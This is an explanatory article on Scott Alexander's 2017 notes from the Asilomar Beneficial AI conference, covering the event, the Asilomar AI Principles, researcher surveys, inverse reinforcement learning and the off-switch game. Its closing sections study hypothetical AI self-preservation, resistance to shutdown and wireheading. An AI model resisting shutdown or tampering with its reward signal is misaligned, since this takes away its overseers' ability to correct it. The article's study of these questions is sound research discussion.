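# Scott Alexander's "Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI" (2017)

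## The conference and the post

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 6 February 2017. It gives ten numbered impressions of a conference he had attended the month before at Asilomar, a conference ground on the California coast. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, held the conference from 5 to 8 January under the name Beneficial AI 2017. More than 150 people came, and their discussions led to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a list of aims for AI research and policy. Alexander's main claim is that the meeting made AI risk a respectable subject for researchers, whether or not they agreed about it.

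AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Alexander mostly means harm from systems far more capable than those of 2017, especially superintelligence, which his *Superintelligence FAQ* defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Alignment, which he calls "goal alignment", is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want. Greater capability does not ensure alignment, because a system can be very effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

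Several of the technical remarks in the post also presuppose reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the behaviour that the trainer wants. Alexander's example is a program that has to hit a target. The trainer rewards attempts that come close, the program repeats whatever earned a reward, and after enough rounds it hits the target. (He calls the trainer's goal a "value function". Specialists would say "reward function", and keep the other term for an estimate of the reward still to come.)

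### The author and his readers

Alexander is a doctor who writes about psychiatry, medicine, economics, politics and AI. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, the introduction to his later blog, he explains that Slate Star Codex grew out of "the rationalist community", a mostly online group that tries to tell truth from falsehood using ideas from probability theory, cognitive science and AI.

Alexander surveyed his readers in the same month as the conference, and about 5,500 answered. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports an average age of 30.6 and a median income of $57,000. A few readers reported incomes of around $10 million, and Alexander kept those answers because he knew that some big venture capitalists read the blog. People who volunteer for a long survey are not a fair sample of an audience, but the post seems to be written for similar readers, since Alexander explains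 reinforcement learning from scratch and assumes they know who David Chalmers is.

By then Alexander had been writing about AI risk for some time, and he dates his interest in it to about 2007. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), he responded to press articles claiming that celebrities feared AI but real AI researchers did not. He listed ten living researchers who had voiced serious concern or expected superhuman AI fairly soon, and added two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He also thought the press had exaggerated the disagreement. As he read them, sceptics and believers both thought that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and both were willing to let a few bright people start on the preliminary problems.

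A follow-up on Slate Star Codex, *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (2015), contains his short argument for taking the risk seriously. It has five steps:

1. If humanity does not destroy itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such an AI will in time overpower humanity so thoroughly that human survival depends on its goals being aligned with ours.
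4. Useful research on alignment is possible now.
5. Since it is possible now, people should probably start now.

Alexander gave each of the first three steps a probability above 95% and each of the last two about 50%. He therefore doubted most whether early research would do any good, and he could learn something about that at a conference full of people doing such research.

He also tried to measure whether arguments like this one change minds. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), he sorted readers by the last digit of their birth dates and gave each group a different essay. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own FAQ. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

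None of this made him a technical expert, and he told the organisers so. He writes that he "tried to fight it off" when they invited him, having never programmed anything harder than a "hello world" exercise. The only reason he reports for the invitation is their reply that they wanted people from many fields, to discuss risks from unemployment to drones to superintelligence. But the invitation was less odd than he makes it sound, because the institute already knew his work. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), published on the institute's site that May, Viktoriya Krakovna, later one of the conference's local organisers, recommended his survey of researchers' opinions. In December the institute republished Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which attacked the newly founded OpenAI's plan to give its research away. He argued that if building superintelligence is a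 race between careful and careless teams, publishing everything helps the careless ones.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The conference was a sequel to one the institute held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, which brought AI researchers together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, then human-level AI, then "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and finally law and ethics. The organisers kept almost exactly that order at Asilomar.

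Funding soon followed the first meeting. The institute issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, which leading researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's DeepMind signed. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, cited their agreement when he promised $10 million for such research. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that by July 2015 the institute had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,186,000 towards the programme. Three of the projects were about learning what people prefer by observing their behaviour. Others dealt with AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons. Alexander's post covers all of these subjects,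 so the mood he saw in the field in 2017 partly reflected work the institute had funded.

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They let most experiments go ahead under safety rules matched to the likely danger, but agreed to hold off on the riskiest, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

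In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Future of Life Institute wrote that its purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". The sponsors were Musk, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines at MIT. Musk and Tallinn also spoke on panels, and Tallinn was a founder of the institute.

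The grant recipients met first, at a workshop from 3 to 5 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full schedule. The recipients presented work on teaching AI systems human values, on proving that software behaves as intended, on control, and on governance. A "red team" panel discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Its members included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest writers on alignment.

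The main programme began on Friday 6 January, with talks on progress since Puerto Rico. The afternoon sessions covered economics, focusing on how automation could raise prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose. Andrew McAfee of MIT and Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia shared a panel with Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Afterwards the psychologist Daniel Kahneman talked about what makes people happy.

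Saturday's sessions covered larger, more speculative questions. In the morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Yann LeCun of Facebook spoke on whether and how anyone would build human-level AI. The afternoon was about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the topic famous, gave a talk and then joined a panel of nine that included Musk, Hassabis and Chalmers. A second panel discussed what technical researchers could do immediately to improve the odds of a good outcome.

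The Sunday morning sessions covered law, policy and ethics. The speakers included Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch; Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services; and Heather Roff, who had a grant from the institute to research keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Everyone left after lunch.

Sceptics of AI risk also attended. Alexander had complained in 2015 that journalists kept quoting the same few researchers, including Andrew Ng and LeCun, to show that experts were not worried. Both men were on panels at Asilomar, as were several people from the list of worried researchers he had compiled in response. Five of the ten living people on that list attended, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington,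 signed the Principles but told the Future of Life Institute that worry about superhuman AI distracted people from nearer dangers such as job loss.

Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. Sam Altman, who sat on the Sunday panel on AI and law, was then co-chair of OpenAI and later became its chief executive. Alexander had publicly criticised Altman's and Musk's plans for OpenAI thirteen months before the conference, which all three attended.

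### The ten points

In the order and numbering of the post, Alexander reports that:

1. the conference was "a coming-out party for AI safety research", with a well-received talk about "breaking the taboo" on the subject;
2. most of the economists there thought that technological unemployment, a lasting loss of work to cheaper machines, had already begun;
3. many people hoped to solve it by teaching truck drivers and mill workers to program;
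4. the newest idea in alignment was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out people's goals from their behaviour;
5. an AI that is unsure of its true goal might not resist when people switch it off;
6. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries ago;
7. a couple of speakers brought up the ethical treatment of reinforcement learners, perhaps as a joke;
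8. most modern machine-learning systems cannot give reasons for their decisions;
9. two teams racing towards superintelligence would probably both skip safety testing;
10. the attendees debated a draft of the Principles, most of which he found to be platitudes.

Alexander writes about the conference as a fan. He spent the first evening "completely star-struck", unable to think of a fitting way to greet the philosopher David Chalmers, who is known for his work on consciousness. He had considered and rejected "Congratulations on being David Chalmers" when Chalmers walked up and asked whether he was the man who wrote Slate Star Codex. The post keeps joking to the end, where Alexander compares brilliant people debating platitudes to the way the senses hallucinate in a sensory deprivation tank.

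He also admits when he did not follow something. He reports that an expert called the problem of how to treat reinforcement learners trivial, because a program behaves the same if its trainer shifts every reward by the same amount. Adding 20 to each reward, for example, turns a scale from −10 to +10 into one from +10 to +30, which has no punishments. Alexander was not sure that he had understood this, that such a shift would change anything a program might feel, or that anyone in the discussion was serious. Remarks like these suggest that his post is a fairly good source on the atmosphere of the conference but a weak one on technical detail.

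The post drew 480 comments. The first commenters argued over whether the biologists of 1975 had been wise or timid. A much longer exchange about jobs followed, prompted by an economist's comparison, reported in the post, of today's workers to horses after the invention of the car. Only 99 of the 5,335 people who answered the relevant questions in Slate Star Codex's January survey commented once a week or more, so the thread is poor evidence of what readers in general took from the post.

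### Who said what

Alexander attributes almost no remarks to named people. He explains that the conference policy discouraged reports of who said what, so that people could talk without worrying about how others would report them. The Puerto Rico meeting had a stricter version, with no press present. The Asilomar organisers called their rule the "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), and posted recordings and slides only with the speaker's approval.

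This makes the post's claims harder for readers to weigh. "Most of the economists" could be three people or ten, and an idea Alexander credits to "the technical people" could come from a keynote or from a chat over dinner. He kept to the rule even when naming someone would have flattered them. He gives his warmest praise to an unnamed Harvard philosophy professor who led the discussion at his table, and commenters immediately began guessing who it was. One wondered what the secrecy could protect, and another answered that a sensible policy is worth keeping even when a single exception would do no harm.

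Readers can still check much of the post, because most speakers agreed to publication. Conn links to videos of nearly all the main talks and panels, so anyone can compare Alexander's account of the economists with Friday afternoon's discussions, or his remarks on arms races with Sunday's. The workshop, where the grant recipients presented most of their technical work, has slides but no videos. The breakout sessions and the lunchtime debate over the Principles have neither. Alexander's account of that debate draws on what he saw at his own table and what his girlfriend and a few friends told him about theirs.

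Other attendees also left accounts. One told the Future of Life Institute that the mix of technologists, economists and ethicists was unlike that of any other AI conference they had attended, which supports Alexander's first impression. In the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers recalled "a palpable sense of shared mission". In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), the director of a Cambridge research centre called the meeting "an important moment in the development of AI". Both organisations had ties to the conference. The institute organised it, and Tallinn, who had helped to pay for it, had co-founded both. Alexander was also on the organisers' side, having publicly argued for AI safety research for two years, but he alone among them wondered in print whether the agreement at the conference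 was real.

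## Whether the conference made AI safety respectable

Alexander's doubt about the agreement takes up half a sentence, at the end of an otherwise admiring first point. The conference, he wrote on Slate Star Codex, "did a great job of creating common knowledge" that everyone thought alignment research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He does not spell out the argument behind the joke, but it seems to go like this:

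1. Many AI researchers were interested in safety and hid it, because they expected their colleagues to think less of them.
2. At Asilomar, prestigious people called for "breaking the taboo", and the audience applauded.
3. Everyone there heard the applause and knew that everyone else had heard it.
4. After that, nobody who had been in the room could assume that the subject was an embarrassment, whatever they privately thought of it.

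### The taboo

The evidence for the first step is a story from one of the talks. A postdoc pursued his interest in AI safety in secret to hide it from his professor, and later learned that the professor was doing the same to hide it from everyone else. This is a single case, and the speaker told it to get rid of the taboo. But one commenter on the post had noticed a similar pattern, in which many knowledgeable people worried in private while most public warnings came from politicians and others whom experts could dismiss as ignorant.

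The taboo cannot have been complete, given Alexander's 2015 list of worried researchers and the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting. He writes that the conference contributed to an "ongoing normalization", which is a more modest claim than saying it broke the taboo by itself.

Alexander also thought it was clever of the organisers to put the afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of the programme. Attendees who were embarrassed by it could tell friends that they had come for the other sessions and heard Elon Musk discuss superintelligence only because they were already there. People also talked about the lucrative grants they had won. The money may have mattered as much as the applause, since academic departments are less likely to laugh at an idea once it has funding.

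### What applause can and cannot reveal

The postdoc and his professor illustrate common knowledge in the technical sense. At first, each has only a private interest. Suppose each secretly finds the other's notes. Both then know that the other is interested, but neither knows that the other has found out, so both keep hiding their interest. If they run into each other at a talk on AI safety, their interest becomes common knowledge. Each knows about the other, knows that the other knows, and so on without end, so further hiding is pointless.

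A round of applause can do the same for a whole hall, but only the fact that people clapped becomes common knowledge. Two imaginary halls each hold 100 researchers. In one, 70 privately think alignment research is valuable, and in the other only 30 do. A famous speaker in each hall calls for breaking the taboo. Everyone who agrees claps, and so do 90% of those who don't, because sitting still while the neighbours applaud is awkward.

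| | Sympathetic hall | Sceptical hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privately agree, and clap | 70 | 30 |
| Privately disagree, but clap | 27 | 63 |
| Total clapping | 97 | 93 |

Suppose two halls each hold 100 people, and 70 agree with the speaker in the first but only 30 in the second. If everyone who agrees claps, along with 90% of the dissenters, 97 people clap in the first hall and 93 in the second. Nobody can hear that difference, so even a careful listener could learn almost nothing from the applause about which hall it was. A listener who counted each clap as a vote would conclude that over 90% agreed in both halls, which is triple the true figure in the second. If only 10% of the dissenters clapped, the totals would be 73 and 37, and the applause would be quite informative. How well applause measures agreement therefore depends on how awkward it is to sit still, and a prestigious speaker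 makes it more awkward.

The people in the sceptical hall have common knowledge of the applause, but they cannot have common knowledge that everyone agrees, because that is false. They share a mistaken belief that the applause meant agreement. This may not matter much to the postdoc. He was afraid of looking foolish, and a colleague who wants to sneer at him now knows that everyone has just seen the subject applauded. AI safety could therefore become respectable in either hall, though a secret ballot in the sceptical one would reveal the disagreement.

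### Going quiet

A commenter asked Alexander whether the conference had changed many minds about superintelligence. He answered that among people who had already thought about the issue, the collective view had shifted without anyone having to change their own mind. The worried people spoke up more and started to feel like the majority, while the unworried spoke up less and started to feel outnumbered. People who had not thought about the issue got the impression that those who had were concerned, and became more concerned themselves.

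Another commenter, Bugmaster, objected that he too would have become less vocal if he had been at the conference, with a lot of authoritative-looking people shouting for safety research. "That's not the same thing as changing my mind," he wrote.

Alexander had more or less conceded this for the people who already had a view. The objection is a bigger problem for his account of the newcomers. Suppose ten people at a dinner have studied the question, five of them worried and five not, and four of the unworried keep quiet. A newcomer hears five worried voices against one and reasonably concludes that the experts are worried. The newcomer really has changed their mind, but on evidence distorted by the silence. It is hard to say whether this happened at Asilomar, because Alexander was reporting an impression and at least one sceptic, Dan Weld, gave his doubts to the organisers on the record.

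A third commenter found it jarring that no report on the conference mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his early role in the field. One reply was that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* let academics cite the ideas without arguing about whose they were. Another was that Yudkowsky had "a bad brand". These are only blog comments, but they fit Alexander's account, in which an idea becomes respectable when people hear prestigious figures support it.

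### The Principles as a ballot

The Asilomar AI Principles were the closest thing to a vote that the conference produced. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and shortened the list by looking for overlap. They surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

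The list has three parts, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

- **Research issues (1 to 5).** The goal of research should be "beneficial intelligence", and investment in AI should come with funding for research on how to use it well.
- **Ethics and values (6 to 18).** Designers should be able to assure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values (Value Alignment), and all of humanity should share in the prosperity that AI creates (Shared Prosperity).
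- **Longer-term issues (19 to 23).** Since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI (Capability Caution). Planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact" (Risks). Superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization" (Common Good).

A survey of every participant is much better evidence of support than applause, because each person has to answer about each principle. But the 90% support applies to each principle separately. Up to a tenth of the participants could have rejected each one, and they could have been different people each time. With 23 principles, it is therefore possible, though unlikely, that nobody at the conference supported the whole list.

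Alexander called the principles "generic platitudes", but some people got very emotionally invested in them, and according to his girlfriend other tables "did everything short of come to blows". A process that starts from overlap and requires 90% approval will favour statements that almost nobody can reject, but the participants could still disagree fiercely about what those statements implied.

Capability Caution is the clearest case. Weld agreed with it at once: "As a scientist, I'm against making strong or unjustified assumptions about anything". But it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon and that people should worry about it. He thought nearer dangers were more pressing, such as a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew the conclusion Weld disliked. He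 argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, just as cryptographers assume the worst case. Both men signed, so a count of signatures doesn't reflect their disagreement.

The principle on existential risk is also open to interpretation. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed the list but asked what "commensurate" meant. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of only 0.000001%. Someone who goes by probability will ignore it, and someone who goes by the possible damage will give it top priority. Someone who multiplies the two, with a world population of 7.5 billion, gets an expected loss of 75 lives, or far more if future generations count. All three could say that their planning was commensurate with the risk.

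The vote shows that at least nine in ten participants, in a group that included well-known sceptics, were willing to support a sentence containing the words "existential risks". That is fairly good evidence for a claim about respectability, and better evidence than the applause, but it does not show that the participants were worried about superintelligence.

### Critics outside the room

The vote was also limited to people the institute had invited. Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but not Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign. The list included transparency only for cases where AI causes harm or has a part in judicial decisions, and he wanted developers to tell the public the purpose and means of every advanced system. Without that,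 he argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to settle the principles' ambiguities in good faith. His best example was shared prosperity, since subsistence payments for everyone who loses a job, together with enormous wealth for the owners of AI, might satisfy the wording.

He responded to the worry that openness would help bad actors by arguing that data was harder to come by than algorithms, and that anyone building a dangerous system would give themselves away by the computing power they used and the data they gathered. That is debatable, but his main complaint does not depend on it. He wrote that if he or his co-authors had been invited, they could have argued for a strong transparency principle, though such a principle might not have won 90% of the votes.

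Stilgoe and Maynard, who study how societies deal with new technology, made a broader complaint in their *Guardian* article *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017). They thought the Principles were "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", which is close to Alexander's verdict. As their title suggests, they wanted to bring the wider public into the discussion. The Future of Life Institute took the criticism well enough to interview them that November. In the interview, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), it asked how the public could have a say as technology companies grew more powerful. Blue and Hogan (2024) continued the complaint in *Getting democracy wrong*, which uses the history of biotechnology to show the limits of the Principles.

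Lin made the best case for the Principles. Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had all put out their own proposals, and he thought the field needed somebody to consolidate them. He called the Principles "something like a meta-analysis". On this view their blandness is a merit, since they were meant to state what the earlier proposals had in common. But he warned that if norms and principles were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride."

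On 30 August 2018 California unanimously adopted a measure supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The California Legislature restated the principles in a later resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Endorsements like these made the principles better known, but the unanimous vote also suggests that legislators saw nothing in them to oppose.

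The number of signatures is uncertain. In April 2026 the counter on the institute's page showed 5,720, but a sentence lower down listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. That sentence is probably out of date.

### From principles to prohibitions

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three, Altman,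 Hassabis and Amodei, had been at Asilomar. Because the heads of the leading labs signed too, the other signatories were not breaking a taboo by warning of extinction.

In September 2025 the institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The 2017 Principles had accepted that people might develop superintelligence, provided that everyone benefited. They mentioned a lack of consensus only as a reason to avoid strong assumptions, but by 2025 the institute regarded it as a reason to forbid the work. The demand for public support also moves partway towards Stilgoe and Maynard's position.

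By April 2026 this statement had 106,385 signatures and the pause letter 31,810, both far more than the Principles. The totals are weak evidence of how widely people agree, because nobody knows how many read the letters and declined to sign. The 90% at Asilomar was a share of a known group, but that group was hand-picked. The prohibition would probably have failed that vote, since several participants were running labs that hoped to build very capable AI.

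The name Asilomar has kept its appeal. After a conference there in April 2026, the organisers issued seven principles on AI in nuclear and biological security, including human control over any use of nuclear weapons. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the secretariat adopted the principles based on deliberations among more than 100 experts.

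### What researchers say in surveys

Private surveys avoid the trouble with applause, since nobody else hears the answer. Alexander mentioned in the comments that Katja Grace and her team at AI Impacts, a research group, had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers and would soon publish the results. They had done so in 2016, which makes that survey a useful baseline from just before the conference. They repeated it in 2022 with 738 respondents and in October 2023 with 2,778, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the answers:

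| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By what year is there a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| If AI did nearly all research and development, how likely is it that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years? (median) | about even | about even | about even |
| How likely is AI vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of machines doing every task better? (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |

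Opinions on the arguments for worrying about superintelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes the conference. The expected date then moved 13 years closer in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Progress in AI seems a much more likely cause of that shift than anything said at Asilomar. The earlier stability of opinion fits Alexander's idea that the collective mind changed while individual minds did not, but it fits equally well with the conference having had no effect on most of the field.

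Grace and colleagues report "broad agreement" that safety research should have a higher priority. So something like the agreement Alexander doubted did exist by 2023, among people with no audience to impress. But the question was about research on minimising risks from AI in general, and more than half of the respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone with only those worries could want more safety research and care little about alignment. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

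*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a newer and larger survey, gives a very different impression. In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers responded to the survey, which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" When the replies were sorted by topic, malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Alignment and control got 4%, and existential risk only 3%, less than the 5.1% for hype.

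These results conflict less than they appear to. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may well think misinformation is certain and name it as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of framing the risks, but a question that allows only one worry leaves out the rest. Neither team is disinterested. Stilgoe, the *Guardian* critic, co-wrote the newer survey and presents the 3% as a "corrective" to the focus on speculative risks, while he and his co-authors describe Grace's organisation as focused on existential risk. The response rate in 2024 was only 7.6%.

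None of these surveys can isolate the effect of the conference. The attendees were a tiny part of a field of many thousands, and the surveys do not compare them with similar researchers who did not attend. Six years also passed between the first two rounds of Grace's survey, and a great deal else happened in that time. A private questionnaire is a poor way to measure a taboo, because a taboo governs what people will say in front of their colleagues. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many of their colleagues they think are worried, and compare their guesses with what the colleagues say in private. If the conference worked as Alexander thought, the guesses would have risen after January 2017 even where the private answers had not.

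The simplest way to measure a single event's effect on opinion is to survey people before and after it, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did for an event at Harvard. The Asilomar organisers surveyed their guests beforehand, but they did so to collect suggestions for the Principles.

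## Learning human values, accepting shutdown and explaining decisions

Four of Alexander's ten points are about technical research. In the first of these, he calls inverse reinforcement learning the "cutting edge" of alignment, although the idea was then about 17 years old. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one of the first papers on it.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions would make a given behaviour optimal and gave three algorithms for finding one. There are always too many candidates, so the program needs a further rule for choosing among them. For instance, any behaviour would be optimal if every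 outcome earned zero.

The method suits narrow tasks with a skilled demonstrator. Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Researchers build a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown numbers, an expert pilot flies the helicopter, and the program works out the numbers from the flight. The researchers can safely assume that the pilot knows how to fly. Everyday behaviour is a less reliable guide to people's values. Alexander wrote in 2017 that "our values predict our actions much less than we might wish", but he thought an AI could address this by treating people's moral statements as behaviour too.

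A comment exchange on Slate Star Codex suggests that this isn't enough. A commenter called Murphy imagined an AI that watches an activist for 10,000 hours and concludes that she cares only about her own family and went to protests about foreign aid because of a man she fancied. Alexander replied that the AI should also count her stated principles, and so diagnose "a failure of will". Another commenter, vV_Vv, answered that the AI could just as well diagnose a failure of truthfulness. Both diagnoses fit everything the activist has said and done.

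Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

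A chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win, a good player who wants to lose, or someone who wants nothing and moves the pieces out of habit. Watching more games won't show which, because all three explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this problem remains even when they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

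When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. A realistic account of human biases is long, and "he wants nothing and just does these things" is shorter. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation that is the exact opposite of the truth but about as simple. An AI that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm even if that explanation fit the data perfectly.

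The designers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, because observation alone can't supply them. This limit is serious but perhaps not fatal. People infer each other's wishes all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that they often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Some researchers had already written down a few of these assumptions. Owain Evans, who spoke in the workshop's session on value learning, had helped build models that infer preferences while allowing for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. But somebody has to choose which biases to include, and the wrong choice will make the inferred values wrong.

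Even a rational person's choices can leave their preferences unclear. Suppose a guest either wants only tea or is equally happy with tea or coffee, and the host thinks these equally likely. If the guest takes tea, the host should be two-thirds sure that the guest wants only tea, because a guest who wants only tea would always take it and the other kind would take it half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves in general that an observer can't become certain in cases like this, however rational the person is. Its solution is a more cooperative arrangement, in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the AI and the AI interprets them as lessons.

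An attendee who commented as pitcairnZA thought Alexander had overstated the importance of inverse reinforcement learning, calling it "one promising approach among a few". The others included top-down and "didactic" methods, and mixtures of several. Alexander replied to a different part of the comment and did not dispute this correction.

### Leaving the goal uncertain

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell said, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro, another attendee, had argued in 2008 that almost any goal would make self-preservation useful. Alexander's fifth point is that making the AI uncertain about its reward might remove this incentive. If an AI knows its understanding of human values is imperfect, it can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it has made a mistake.

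*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), published two months before the conference, gives a mathematical version of the argument. Three of its four authors attended, and the Future of Life Institute had helped pay for the work. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much a person would value it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

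Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring** to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person ever makes a mistake.

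The next table keeps the person's error rate at 10% and varies the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

In this example, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. That rule seems sensible when the person really is a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The rule is less reassuring when an AI only estimates that people are poor judges.

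Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more doubtful strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making it as doubtful as possible. The researchers' calculations assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that for any beliefs and any kind of human error, the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

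Alexander also hoped that reward uncertainty would prevent wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the reward signal instead of doing its task. Two commenters quoted an early version of the post in which such AIs "treat the world as information about a reward function", but in the current version they treat "the reward signal" as information. The current wording makes the point about wireheading clearer. If the signal is only evidence of what people want, an AI that seizes control of it destroys that evidence and gains nothing. The earlier wording is closer to the off-switch game, where the robot learns from what a person does.

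### When the AI's assumptions are wrong

One commenter, meltedcheesefondue, who had met Alexander at the conference, doubted that "a whole bunch of problems" would go away. He accepted that some might, but wrote that in certain limit cases the design is "exactly as dangerous as simply receiving rewards". He did not describe the cases, but the table contains one, since a robot that has become nearly certain behaves much like one with a fixed goal.

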